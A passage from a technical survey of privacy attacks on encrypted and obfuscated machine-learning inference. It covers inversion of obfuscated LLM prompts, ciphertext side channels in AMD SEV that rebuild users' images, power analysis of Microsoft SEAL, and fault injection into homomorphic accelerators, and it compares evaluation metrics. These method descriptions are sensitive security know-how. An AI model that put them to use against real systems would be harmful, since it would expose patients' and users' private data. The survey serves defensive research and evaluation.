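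They tried attacks that target weaknesses in the obfuscation, attacks that use trained inversion networks, and attacks that count how often each token appears. The attack from *Hidden No More* was among them. On the DeepSeek model, the attacks recovered fewer than 5 percent of tokens. If that figure counts every occurrence, always guessing one very common word would do about as well. Counting tokens is an obvious attack because a fixed permutation of the vocabulary works like a simple substitution cipher. The same word always gets the same number, so its frequency helps identify it, and more reliably as the server receives more text.

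Lin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the information that AloePri leaks, which STIP's distance-correlation argument did not provide. *DeepInvert* appeared five months later, so they could not have tested AloePri against its attack, which learns from the users' own disguised prompts. *DeepInvert* covers nine schemes, but AloePri is not among them. Its attack succeeded against ObfusLM, which also renumbers the vocabulary, but that doesn't show whether it would work on AloePri, which transforms the weights throughout the model.

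AloePri takes a lot of work to set up because the client needs a copy of the model and must transform all of it. For the DeepSeek model, this means processing at least several hundred gigabytes. A bank might do this once a year, but a private user with a few questions would be unlikely to.

### Fresh mixtures for every batch

GELO, the system of Belikov and Fedotov, keeps prompts inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the cloud company is not supposed to be able to read. Processors with this protection are scarce, so GELO sends some of the largest multiplications in the attention step to ordinary graphics processors. It first mixes the hidden states of all tokens in a batch, preferably from several users. If $H$ contains the hidden states and $A$ is a random invertible matrix, the ordinary processor receives $U=AH$, multiplies it by the public weights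 $W$ and returns $UW$. The protected processor then computes

$$A^{-1}(AHW)=HW.$$

Suppose two hidden states are the single numbers 3 and 5, and the weight is 10. The protected processor might send their sum, 8, and the first plus twice the second, 13. It gets back 80 and 130. Subtracting 80 from 130 gives 50, the correct product for 5, and subtracting 50 from 80 gives 30, the correct product for 3. The ordinary processor receives only 8 and 13, which other pairs of hidden states could also produce under a different mixture.

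GELO draws a new matrix for every batch, so an attacker can't combine observations from many batches to work out a fixed secret. A single batch can still reveal something. The fastest and most accurate choice for $A$ is a rotation, but rotations preserve lengths. If a rotation turns the values 3 and 4 into 5 and 0, the sum of their squares is still 25. For full hidden states, the attacker can compute

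$$U^{\top}U=H^{\top}H,$$

which shows how the numbers in the hidden states vary together across the batch. Belikov and Fedotov propose either using matrices that are not rotations, which takes more computation and can magnify rounding errors, or adding random "shield" rows to the batch. Shields that made up about 5 percent of the rows and were 4 to 10 times as large as the real ones were enough to stop one family of statistical attacks.

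In tests, Llama-2 7B protected with GELO chose the same next token as the unprotected model every time at full precision and 98.8 percent of the time in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The extra computation added 20 to 30 percent to the running time in a controlled test, but in a working prototype, moving data between the processors took most of the time.

Belikov and Fedotov tried statistical methods for separating mixed signals, attacks that start from some known hidden states, and a transformer with about 60 million parameters that they trained to undo the mixing. All of them failed against strong mixing with shields. The transformer received complete mixtures, an advantage over a real attacker, who might first have to work out which rows belong together. Belikov and Fedotov took its failure as a reason not to attempt a complete attack from the processor's memory to the text of a prompt.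 That was reasonable for saving effort, but 60 million parameters is small for a transformer, and a larger one might do better.

Huang and colleagues did not test GELO either. *DeepInvert* is designed for schemes that send a separate disguised value for each token, but GELO sends only mixtures of many tokens. The attacks in *Hidden No More* also compare candidates with individual hidden states. Belikov and Fedotov do not list these attacks among their tests. Their analysis assumes that the protected processor keeps its secrets, and excludes an attacker who measures its timing or memory use.

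## Leakage through the hardware that runs encrypted models

GELO depends on a trusted processor, and every other encrypted system also runs on a physical machine. A machine's timing, power use or memory accesses can act as a side channel, an unintended source of information that reveals secrets the security proof does not cover. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the machine so that it computes something wrong. The attacks below require physical access to the machine or control over its software, whereas Bian and colleagues recovered CKKS keys from the client's reactions alone.

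A trusted execution environment (TEE), which GELO uses, is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the memory of the programs inside it. Intel's SGX is one example. Another, AMD's SEV, protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. The network inside computes on ordinary numbers, which avoids the extra computation of homomorphic encryption. The cloud company still controls the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, but should see only encrypted memory.

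### Equal values, equal ciphertexts

In its guidance on ciphertext visibility, AMD (2022) explains that SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and that the ciphertext depends on the key, the content and the block's address. Writing the same content to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can read the ciphertexts can tell whether a write changed the content, but can't decrypt it. Producing a fresh ciphertext for each write would require a counter for every block, which would take up memory.

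Suppose a network layer computes 2.1, −0.4, 0.8 and −1.3. ReLU turns these into 2.1, 0, 0.8 and 0, and the program writes them one by one to memory that already contains zeros. The ciphertext changes only at the first and third writes, so the observer learns that those two values were positive, much as the helper in SCSDF learned the signs of hidden numbers.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to reconstruct the images and videos that users submit to a protected network. Earlier researchers had recovered cryptographic keys through the same side channel. Keys are easier to recover because each observation can reveal one bit exactly, while a value inside a network summarises a whole region of an image.

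The attacker controls the host machine's operating system or hypervisor and can read its encrypted memory. A TEE should withstand even an attacker this powerful. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights or design, and receives only a label for each query. But it must submit its own images to the same network and record the resulting memory patterns as training data. A host that runs a hospital's private model but cannot query it would lack this data.

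### From memory patterns to pictures

The attacker first trains a network to turn a recorded pattern into an image $h$. For handwritten digits, this was enough. For faces and X-rays, $h$ is blurred and usually unrecognisable, because the target network has discarded many details. The attacker then looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$p(h\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The first factor measures how well $x$ would match $h$ after losing the same kinds of detail, and the second measures how realistic $x$ is. The attacker trains one network to imitate the loss of detail and a GAN to produce realistic images. Training took between 15 minutes and about 5 hours on one graphics card, and the trained system could recover about 100 inputs in under a second.

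Yuan and colleagues tested PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common frameworks for running networks, as well as TVM and Glow, which compile a network into a standalone program. Their data included MNIST digits, celebrity portraits, chest X-rays, ImageNet photographs and videos of people performing six actions. The attacker never had the target images. In some tests it also had no images of the same kind, and had to recover the digits 0 to 4 after training only on 5 to 9, or X-rays of diseased chests after training only on healthy ones.

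To test whether a reconstruction resembled its original, the team compared it with the original and 99 other inputs of the same class. Guessing would pick the right one 1 percent of the time. The table shows how often the original was the closest match for inputs submitted by users:

| Inputs | Attacker's own data | Glow, detailed log | PyTorch, detailed log | Glow, coarse log | PyTorch, coarse log |
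|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | All ten digits | 98.3% | 69.3% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Faces | Other people | 87.3% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Half of the diseases | 84.5% | 63.9% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Healthy chests only | 66.5% | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |
| ImageNet photographs | All 100 classes | 92.7% | 81.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Videos | Other people, same actions | 51.5% | 37.2% | not tested | not tested |

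The detailed logs came from an emulation because SEV-Step, a tool that can follow a protected program one instruction at a time, didn't work with the current AMD firmware. The team recorded the writes with Intel's Pin instead, which gave identical results on programs that SEV-Step could still handle. For the coarse logs, the team used CipherLeak, which records only the last write to each page of memory. The coarse results are therefore the better guide to what an attacker could achieve on the hardware of the time, but they aren't directly comparable with the detailed ones because the team also switched to a larger network, a vision transformer.

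An attacker can miss most of the writes and still learn a lot. When the team kept only one write in 64 from an early layer, the target network still gave 83.9 percent of the recovered digits the same label as the originals. The figure was 60.3 percent for a later layer, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

When the attacker had only healthy examples, the X-rays it recovered received the same diagnosis as the originals 78.1 percent of the time with Glow and 68.8 percent with PyTorch. Yuan and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline of one in 14, because the network distinguishes 14 diseases. If the network names some diseases far more often than others, always guessing the most common one would beat that baseline. The comparison with 99 images of the same class is stronger evidence, because knowing the diagnosis doesn't help there.

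Even so, the GAN invents some of what a reconstruction shows. Most of the 500 recovered faces the team inspected looked identical to the originals, but some were missing a cap or lettering. Such objects are rare in portraits and irrelevant to face recognition, so neither the memory pattern nor the GAN supplied them. An unusual finding in an X-ray might disappear in the same way, but the team did not ask doctors to compare the scans.

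The attack can also recover training images. Yuan and colleagues trained new networks on recovered images, and the best agreed with the target network on more than 98 percent of test inputs. In *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the same group used this side channel to generate weights for copies of protected networks, which had test accuracies of 77 to 97 percent.

Networks usually access the same memory addresses whatever the input, so the group considers older side channels useless for recovering inputs. Activation functions, which are applied to each layer's weighted sums, can be an exception. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) found that popular machine-learning frameworks widely use ones whose memory accesses depend on the input, and used those accesses to recover the weights of networks running in SGX.

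### AMD's fixes and their limits

Yuan and colleagues report no response from AMD to their attack, but the company had been dealing with this side channel since 2021. AMD rated the original attack on cryptographic keys as medium severity and released a fix for its third-generation EPYC server processors. The fix disguises the contents of processor registers when the processor saves them to memory, but it does not cover the rest of a program's memory, where a network stores its intermediate values.

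For that memory, AMD's 2022 guidance asks programmers to change their software by storing a random number next to each sensitive value, combining the data with a random mask, or writing results to a new address. These methods work in principle, but networks write so many values that the overhead adds up. Adding 8 random bytes to every 8 bytes of data, as in one of AMD's examples, would double the memory needed for intermediate values. *Cipherfix* adds such protection to existing programs automatically, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that it would work for networks because it mainly repairs patterns found in cryptographic code.

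They suggest adding slight noise to intermediate values, keeping more values in registers, merging neighbouring operations and filling unused memory with random numbers. They did not test these as defences, and their results show that merging is not enough. TVM merges ReLU with the preceding operation, which avoids many of the zeros that leak information, but these zeros reappear when the program rearranges its data. Digits recovered from TVM kept their label 97.33 percent of the time, compared with 97.88 percent for Glow. Filling unused memory with random numbers would hide a zero only the first time the program writes to an address.

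Newer hardware offers a more direct fix. In a February 2026 bulletin on *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring side channels, AMD said that the Ciphertext Hiding feature on its Zen 5 processors addresses ciphertext visibility. CipherSteal requires reading ciphertexts, so the feature should stop a malicious hypervisor from running the attack on those machines. AMD also described the toolkit's techniques as already known and outside the protection it promises. It advised programmers to write code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets, but this would not have stopped CipherSteal, because the attacked networks already behaved that way.

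Intel's systems also encrypt equal values to the same ciphertext, but Wilke explains in a dissertation on TEEs that SGX and its newer counterpart TDX prevent software from reading the ciphertexts. An attacker would probably need physical access to use CipherSteal against them.

Physical access defeats many of these restrictions. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.Fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract secrets from SGX, TDX and AMD systems, including those with Ciphertext Hiding. AMD does not promise protection against attackers with physical access. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, the company declined to fix another attack because it required access to the motherboard. The need for physical access may reassure a hospital that fears hackers, but it is less reassuring if the hospital distrusts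 the cloud company, whose staff can open the servers.

Software flaws can also undo the protection. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* that a malicious host could read confidential memory on Zen 5 processors. AMD published firmware updates for three processor generations in April 2026, but customers depend on their cloud provider to install them.

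### Reading the encryption error from a power measurement

With homomorphic encryption, the cloud never handles readable data, but the client's device does. Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues (2022), in *RevEAL*, measured the power a device draws while it encrypts a message with Microsoft's SEAL library. They attacked BFV, the scheme for whole numbers, which produces two ciphertext parts:

$$c_0=\Delta m+p_0u+e_1,\qquad c_1=p_1u+e_2 .$$

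Here $m$ is the message, $\Delta$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ form the public key. The device draws a new $u$ and new small errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ for each message. Anyone who learns the errors can calculate $u$ from the second equation and then $m$ from the first. This reveals one message but not the secret key, so the attacker has to measure each encryption separately.

SEAL version 3.2 ran different instructions depending on whether a coefficient of the error was positive, negative or zero. These instructions drew visibly different amounts of power, and the team identified all signs correctly from a single measurement. The exact values were harder to identify because power consumption depends partly on how many ones a number contains in binary, and 1, 2 and 4 each contain one. The program also converted negative numbers to positive ones, which gave the attacker a second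 clue to their values. The team recognised −1 in 95.7 percent of cases and −2 in 92.5 percent, but 1 in only 31.8 percent and 2 in 27.7 percent.

Aydin and colleagues calculated that these clues reduce the work of recovering a message from $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{4.4}$, or roughly 21. The signs alone would reduce it only to about $2^{84}$, which is still far too much for most attackers. The lower figure may be too optimistic because the team treated most of the guesses as practically certain, although they got most of the small positive values wrong in their own tests. They estimated the remaining work but did not report carrying out the final step, so the true figure could lie anywhere between $2^{4.4}$ and $2^{84}$.

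The attacker needs physical access to the client's device and a chance to study its power consumption beforehand. Aydin and colleagues prepared with 220,000 samples from the same device they later attacked, a simple processor running at 1.5 MHz, a speed typical of small embedded chips. They expect faster devices to require better equipment. A sensor that a patient takes home is therefore a more plausible target than a server in a locked hospital room.

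Microsoft had already replaced the vulnerable code in version 3.6, released in November 2020, and the team informed the company before publishing. The team did not examine whether the new code leaks in other ways. For remaining weaknesses, it recommends processing the coefficients in random order and avoiding instructions that depend on secret values. *Leaking secrets in homomorphic encryption with side-channel attacks* later found a more serious leak in SEAL. It recovered coefficients of the secret key from a single measurement of power or electromagnetic radiation. That exposes everything encrypted under the key, but the attacker has to take the measurement while the device is generating the key.

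### Faults that change an encrypted result

Homomorphic encryption alone can't show that the server made only the agreed changes to a ciphertext. In *GlitchFHE*, Mankali, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) exploited this by using faults in accelerators, the specialised chips that speed up encrypted computing, to change the result that the client decrypts. If the client had sent an encrypted medical scan, the attack could make the diagnosis wrong without revealing the scan.

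The attacker must cause a fault at the right time and place without seeing the data. A random error might turn the result into obvious nonsense, so the attacker must also control how the error affects the decrypted output. Mankali and colleagues developed a method for analysing these effects with few faults. They applied it to image processing, neural networks and polynomial calculations under CKKS and BFV, in software and on physical hardware, and concluded that such attacks are a serious threat.

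Fault attacks matter more when the cloud company is honest but somebody else can tamper with its hardware, because a dishonest company could run a different computation instead. Restricting access to the machines therefore helps, although the client can't verify that the company does so.

Accidental faults have the same effect, and the server can't notice a wrong result because it can't read the result. *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (Rajagede and Solihin, 2025) studies how memory errors affect several schemes and how well existing safeguards work. *An Efficient Fault-Tolerance Scheme for CKKS Computation on CPUs* (2026) proposes protection for ordinary processors. Safeguards designed for accidental faults may fail against an attacker who chooses faults that evade them.

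If the server had to prove that it computed the agreed function, the client could detect a wrong result, whatever caused it. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes shortcomings in earlier attempts to provide such proofs and tests new approaches based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the client that the computation was correct without revealing anything else. It concludes that homomorphic encryption still needs proof methods designed specifically for it.

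## What the cases share and how far their results compare

The table below groups the main attacks by where the private data comes out.

| Source of the leak | Scheme and attack | Attacker | What the attacker sees | What it needs beforehand | What it recovers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | Functional-encryption digit classifiers (Carpov and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Up to ten decrypted values per image | The classifier and similar digits | Approximate image | With five values, the label-only MSE is 1.11 to 1.5 times as high |
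| Intermediate values | CryptoNN and FENet (Ioniță and Ioniță) | Honest-but-curious server | First-layer sums | The weights | Exact image, given enough sums | MSE of about $10^{-29}$ |
| Intermediate values | Shuffled language models (Thomas and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Shuffled hidden states | The model's weights | Prompt, word for word | At least 97.6% of texts |
| Intermediate values | Two-party inference (Lehmkuhl and colleagues) | Malicious client | Class scores after it shifts its shares | The network's layout | Model weights | 22 to 312 times fewer queries than ordinary extraction |
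| Encodings | Tanaka's scrambling (Sirichotedumrong and Kiya) | Honest-but-curious server | Scrambled image | Plain and scrambled pairs under the same key | Approximate image | SSIM of 0.91 |
| Encodings | InstaHide (Carlini and colleagues) | Anyone with the encodings | 5,000 encodings | Public images for training | All 100 private images | Nearly identical by eye |
| Encodings | NeuraCrypt (Carlini and colleagues) | Anyone with the encodings | Encodings in random order | All the original X-rays | Which encoding belongs to which X-ray | 100% of 14,643 |
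| Encodings | ObfusLM (*DeepInvert*) | Honest-but-curious server | Disguised prompts | Unrelated public texts | Most of each prompt | 73.5% to 80.4% of tokens |
| Outputs | Vicious classifiers (Malekzadeh and Gündüz) | Server with a dishonest model | Class scores | Images for training | Approximate image | SSIM of 0.84 for portraits |
| Outputs | CKKS with shared results (Li and Micciancio) | Honest-but-curious observer | A ciphertext and its decrypted result | Nothing secret | Secret key | A few seconds |
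| Client reactions | CKKS with a range check (Bian and colleagues) | Malicious server | Whether the client accepts each answer | Public key and rotation keys | Secret key | 6,832 queries for 4,096 coefficients |
| Hardware | AMD SEV (Yuan and colleagues) | Malicious host | Which memory blocks change | Its own images, run through the same network | Approximate image | Right X-ray out of 100 in 84.5% of cases, or 26.3% with a coarse log |
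| Hardware | SEAL encryption (Aydin and colleagues) | Someone with access to the device | Power consumption | 220,000 samples from the same device | One message per measurement | Estimated work of $2^{4.4}$ steps |

All of these attacks use information the system reveals while it runs, rather than solving the mathematical problem behind a cipher. How much other data the attacker needs depends on how fully that information determines the secret. A decrypted CKKS result or a full set of first-layer sums determines it completely, so the attacker needs no sample data. Ten values from a digit classifier leave most of the image undetermined, so the attacker has to fill in the rest using digits written by other people.

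The results in the last column are hard to compare. A recovered key is the same loss whichever attack produced it, but the two SSIM scores come from different kinds of images. Tanaka's 0.91 is for photographs 96 pixels wide, while the 0.84 is for portraits 32 pixels wide, on which a decoder scored 0.52 while producing little more than an average face.

### What squared error and SSIM measure

The MSE depends on the brightness scale. A reconstruction that is 0.1 too bright everywhere on a scale from 0 to 1 still shows everything in the original image, and its MSE is 0.01. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the same reconstruction has an MSE of about 650.

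A copy of an image can lose the whole picture and still have the same MSE as a copy that preserves it. Take a fine checkerboard with squares of brightness 0.4 and 0.6. A copy that is uniformly 0.1 too bright has squares of 0.5 and 0.7, so the pattern is intact. A flat grey copy of 0.5 has no pattern, but every pixel is also off by 0.1, so both copies have an MSE of 0.01. With its usual constants, SSIM gives about 0.98 for the bright copy and 0.08 for the grey one.

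The MSE also has to be compared with how much the images vary. If the images in a collection differ from their average by an MSE of 0.01, an attacker who submits the average scores 0.01 without any leaked information. In a collection that varies by 0.06, a reconstruction with the same score would capture five sixths of the variation. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, lists a defence that raised the reconstruction error for portraits from 0.0114 to 0.0448. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical error per pixel rose from 11 to 21 percent of the range, but this doesn't establish whether anybody could still recognise the faces.

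SSIM can also miss visible differences between images. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya applied the training-free attack to Tanaka's scheme and to the GAN-based transformation and got average scores of 0.108 and 0.109, respectively, but they could make out more by eye in the pictures from Tanaka's scheme.

Scores for reconstructed text have a similar problem. *Model Inversion Attacks* warns that perplexity, a common score for generated text, measures how fluent the text is, not how much of the original it recovers. A fluent reconstruction that names the wrong illness would still score well.

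### Checking the measures against people

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested whether people could recognise reconstructed images. They attacked 14 classifiers for each of five image collections, mainly with a method that reconstructs training images from shared gradients. Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority answer counted. For everyday objects, they chose what the picture showed from a list of 20 possibilities or answered "none". For faces and dog breeds, they saw an original and a reconstruction side by side and said whether both showed the same person or breed. The team included mismatched pairs to catch people who said yes too readily.

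The team then ranked the 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once according to the human judges and once according to each measure. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two such rankings. It is 1 if they agree on the order of every pair of classifiers and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Signs in the table are set so that positive values mean agreement with the human judges. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from an original image and its reconstruction, and FID compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of originals.

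| Images | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

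For CIFAR-100, rankings by PSNR matched the human judges' rankings for 67 of the 91 pairs of classifiers and reversed them for the other 24. Someone who used PSNR to choose the safer of two systems would therefore have chosen wrongly about a quarter of the time. SSIM, which performed so well on the checkerboard, did worse than MSE on CIFAR-100.

PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale, but the two give different results, most clearly on Imagenette. This is probably because a few very good reconstructions raise an average PSNR far more than they lower an average MSE. Small differences in the table mean little because, with only 14 classifiers, two unrelated rankings would typically give a $\tau$ of about 0.2, positive or negative, by chance.

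SemSim, the team's own measure, is a network trained on the human judgements. It agreed best with people in every row, even though the team always tested it on a collection left out of its training. It still misordered about one pair in seven on most collections, and one in five for dogs.

These results apply only partly to encrypted classification. For everyday objects, Sun and colleagues counted a leak whenever people recognised the class. In functional encryption, the server is supposed to learn the class, so a picture that people can recognise only as a frog reveals nothing extra. The portrait test is closer to what a patient would worry about, because it concerns the individual.

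Scoring attacks with a classifier would be cheaper than asking people. Sun and colleagues tried two CIFAR-100 classifiers, with accuracies of 82 and 65 percent, and obtained a $\tau$ of 0.70 and 0.50 respectively. But Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that these scores can be badly wrong when the attack itself works by producing images that a classifier accepts. They studied attacks that try to reconstruct the face of a person in a face recogniser's training data. Researchers normally score these attacks with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, and count a success if it identifies the right person.

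Ho and colleagues instead showed each reconstruction to Google's Gemini 2.0 model next to four real photographs of the target, and asked whether they depicted the same individual. For dogs, the question was about the breed. They tested 27 combinations of attack, defence, network and image collection. These are some of the success rates:

| Attack | Private images | Attacker's own images | Second classifier | Gemini |
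|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub portraits | Other portraits (FFHQ) | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub portraits | Other portraits (FFHQ) | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub portraits | Faces from artworks (MetFaces) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI | CelebA portraits | Portraits from the same collection | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI | CelebA portraits | Other portraits (FFHQ) | 88.67% | 48.47% |
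| PPA | Stanford Dogs | Animal faces (AFHQ) | 81.98% | 74.58% |

In one case, the second classifier accepted 99 percent of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. The attack adjusts an image until the target network assigns the name high confidence, and the adjustments can produce patterns a person would not recognize. Another network trained for the same task on the same photographs often responds to the same patterns.

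As a control, the team gave the second classifier photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name. It accepted fewer than 1 percent of these photographs, compared with 74 to 98 percent of the failed reconstructions in the same tests. The control is somewhat too easy, because a failed reconstruction may still have the target's hair or jaw, while a random stranger usually has neither.

Gemini also misjudges some images. Four people rated each of 300 reconstructions, and the team kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 percent of the images that people had accepted, but also 23 percent of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15.13 percent for Gemini and 43.70 percent for the second classifier. So the standard method does exaggerate, but the figure of 99 percent depends on Gemini's judgements being correct.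 Leaving out the 85 disputed images probably also made Gemini look more reliable than it is on hard cases.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of defences. One defence trains only the later layers of the network on private photographs. With the second classifier as judge, it cut an attack's success rate from 84.69 to 34.17 percent, lower than the 43.47 and 42.52 percent for two defences that remove some of the network's shortcut connections. With Gemini as judge, it cut the rate only from 28.68 to 25.09 percent, while the other two brought it below 20 percent.

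Some studies of attacks on protected systems also use a network to score the results. Yuan and colleagues, for example, counted how often the target network gave a recovered digit its original label. Their attacker did not have the network's weights and could not tune images to produce that label, so the problem is less likely in their results.

### First-layer sums and shared gradients

Ioniță and Ioniță compare their attack on CryptoNN with two attacks on collaborative (or federated) learning, where participants share only gradients, the corrections to the network's weights. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random image and label, calculate the gradients $\nabla W'$ that these would produce, and adjust both to minimise

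$$\|\nabla W'-\nabla W\|^2,$$

where $\nabla W$ stands for the gradients the victim shared. As the gradients approach each other, the random image usually turns into the victim's.

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) pursued a different goal in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, training a classifier to recognise a property of the training data from the updates. For example, while the shared network was learning to recognise gender, the classifier could detect whether the people in the photographs wore glasses. They could also tell whether a particular person appeared in a batch of photographs, with a ROC AUC of 0.9 even when half the pictures showed other people.

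Ioniță and Ioniță present all three attacks in one chart of MSE on CIFAR images. They report errors of about $10^{-29}$ for their own exact method, $10^{-3}$ for Zhu and colleagues and 0.2 for Melis and colleagues. The chart's axis ends at 0.05, so a bar of 0.2 would not fit on it.

The larger problem is that the property attack produces no image, so it has no MSE. The figure probably comes from Zhu and colleagues, who report an error above 0.2 for an earlier method that generates images with a GAN and cite Melis and colleagues for it. But Melis and colleagues discuss GAN attacks mainly to explain their limits. They note that a GAN used against a gender classifier produces a generic female face, which doesn't reveal whether a specific woman was in the training data.

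The comparison with Zhu and colleagues makes more sense, since both attacks recover pictures, but the experiments differ in more than the method. Zhu and colleagues used a ResNet-56 with random weights and replaced its ReLU with a smooth function because their method needs one. Participants in collaborative learning also average their gradients over a batch of images, which slows the attack, while CryptoNN's server receives separate sums for each image.

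Neither kind of observation is always the more revealing. Suppose the first layer is dense and each neuron adds a constant $b_i$, called a bias, to its weighted sum. For a single image, the gradients of the error $L$ satisfy

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\,x_j ,$$

so dividing one gradient by the other gives the pixel $x_j$. For the three-pixel image with values 3, 4 and 6, a neuron whose bias gradient is 0.2 has weight gradients of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. Dividing by 0.2 restores the image exactly. One neuron is enough here, whereas the server in CryptoNN needs three sums.

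*Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) uses both exact equations and gradient matching, and traces part of the leakage to the network's architecture. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) repeats the property attack but reports the opposite result. An attacker who saw the values inside the network inferred more about private attributes than one who saw only gradients.

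The gap between $10^{-29}$ and $10^{-3}$ therefore does not show which kind of system exposes more. The gap would also hardly matter to a patient, because an MSE of $10^{-3}$ is a typical error of about 3 percent per pixel, which leaves the picture plainly visible.

Another table by Ioniță and Ioniță lists whether each attack works with a single sample. It has "yes" for their own attack and "no" for the one by Carpov and colleagues. The latter's inversion network needs many example digits for training, but once trained, it reconstructs an unknown digit from one set of released values. The column mixes up what the attacker must prepare with what it must observe about the victim. The entries for required "features" are also doubtful. The table has "yes" for Carpov and colleagues, presumably because of the training examples, but "no" for Melis and colleagues, although their property attack needs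 examples labelled with the property.

### What a fair comparison has to state

As a sensible minimum, Melis and colleagues require an attacker to learn more about the private inputs than about other members of their class. For an encrypted classifier, this means comparing every attack with one that sees only the permitted output. Carpov and colleagues made this comparison with their label-only network. Malekzadeh and Gündüz compared their reconstructions with the average image, which is a weaker test because the label already narrows down the possible images.

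For yes-or-no attributes, the comparison needs base rates. One way to put different studies on the same scale is to ask how much of the possible improvement over guessing an attack achieved:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{guessing}}{1-\text{guessing}} .$$

The font attack by Ryffel and colleagues reached 96.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which is 94 percent of the possible improvement. Fredrikson and colleagues raised the accuracy for a genetic marker from 36 to 58 percent, which is 34 percent of the possible improvement.

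The attacker's data can affect the result more than the choice of attack. The IFGMI attack almost never worked, as evaluated with Gemini, when the attacker had faces from artworks instead of ordinary portraits. A result obtained with data from the same collection as the victim's is close to a best case for the attacker.

Studies should also state how many inputs share a key, since using separate keys was enough to defeat the inverse network on pixel-wise encryption. For InstaHide, the main attack's success rate can't be interpreted without the number of encodings per picture.

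An average error can hide the people who are worst affected. Suppose an attack reconstructs 99 scans with an MSE of 0.05, no better than guessing the average picture, and one scan perfectly. The mean error is 0.0495, so the attack looks like a complete failure even though one patient has lost all privacy. Printing the best and worst reconstruction of each digit, as Carpov and colleagues did, is a simple way to avoid this.

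A comparison of defences must include how much accuracy they lose. Zhu and colleagues could stop their own attack by adding enough noise to the gradients, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.3 to 45.3 percent. With a tenth of that noise, accuracy was 73.3 percent and the attack still worked. The models compared must also have had the same amount of training. Ioniță and Ioniță describe their remedy, MITIG2, as more accurate than CryptoNN, but after two passes through the data MITIG2 reached 92.6 percent and CryptoNN 95.49 percent. MITIG2 needed five passes to match CryptoNN, though these took only two minutes.

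For key recovery, the number of queries is meaningful only relative to the key's entropy. When Bian and colleagues attacked CKKS keys with 4,096 coefficients, a sparse key took about a twentieth as many queries as an ordinary one. But the sparse key contains only about 298 bits, so the attack on it needed 1.13 queries per bit, slightly more than the 1.05 for the ordinary key. The attack on the sparse key also recovered only the positions of the non-zero coefficients, which account for about 266 of those bits, so it needed about 1.27 queries per bit recovered.

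The output of each query matters just as much, since a list of class scores can carry far more information than a single label. This largely explains why Lehmkuhl and colleagues report low query counts and Chen and Fan report high ones. Results can also differ because the schemes do. Bian and colleagues contrast their roughly 1.7 queries per coefficient with about 22 in earlier reaction attacks, but the earlier attacks targeted exact schemes, where the attacker had to construct queries differently.

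### Why a failed attack proves little

When a trained network fails to reconstruct an input, the experiment alone doesn't show whether the information is missing or the network failed to find it. Carpov and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound on the leakage, and the same applies to every learned attack in the table.

A trained network could not reliably undo InstaHide's random sign flips, and more training data might not have helped much, but a plain search through the random-number generator's starting values could recover every sign. Although neural networks are good at finding gradual statistical patterns, they are poor at guessing the state of a random-number generator, where one wrong bit changes the whole output.

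A simpler method can also succeed where a trained one fails, as the training-free attack did on pixel-wise encryption with separate keys. A better network may later appear, as *DeepInvert* did for ObfusLM.

A failed attack is more informative if the same attack works on a weaker version of the scheme, because this rules out a network that was too small or badly trained as the reason for the failure. Yala and colleagues included this check when they tested NeuraCrypt, but Carlini and colleagues still solved the matching challenge by using information that the earlier attacks had ignored.

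Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, and it covers only those that fit its assumptions. One example is the minimum reconstruction error that Hwang and colleagues calculate. If a study reports both such a minimum and the error of the best known attack, the difference between them is the most that a better attack could reduce the error.
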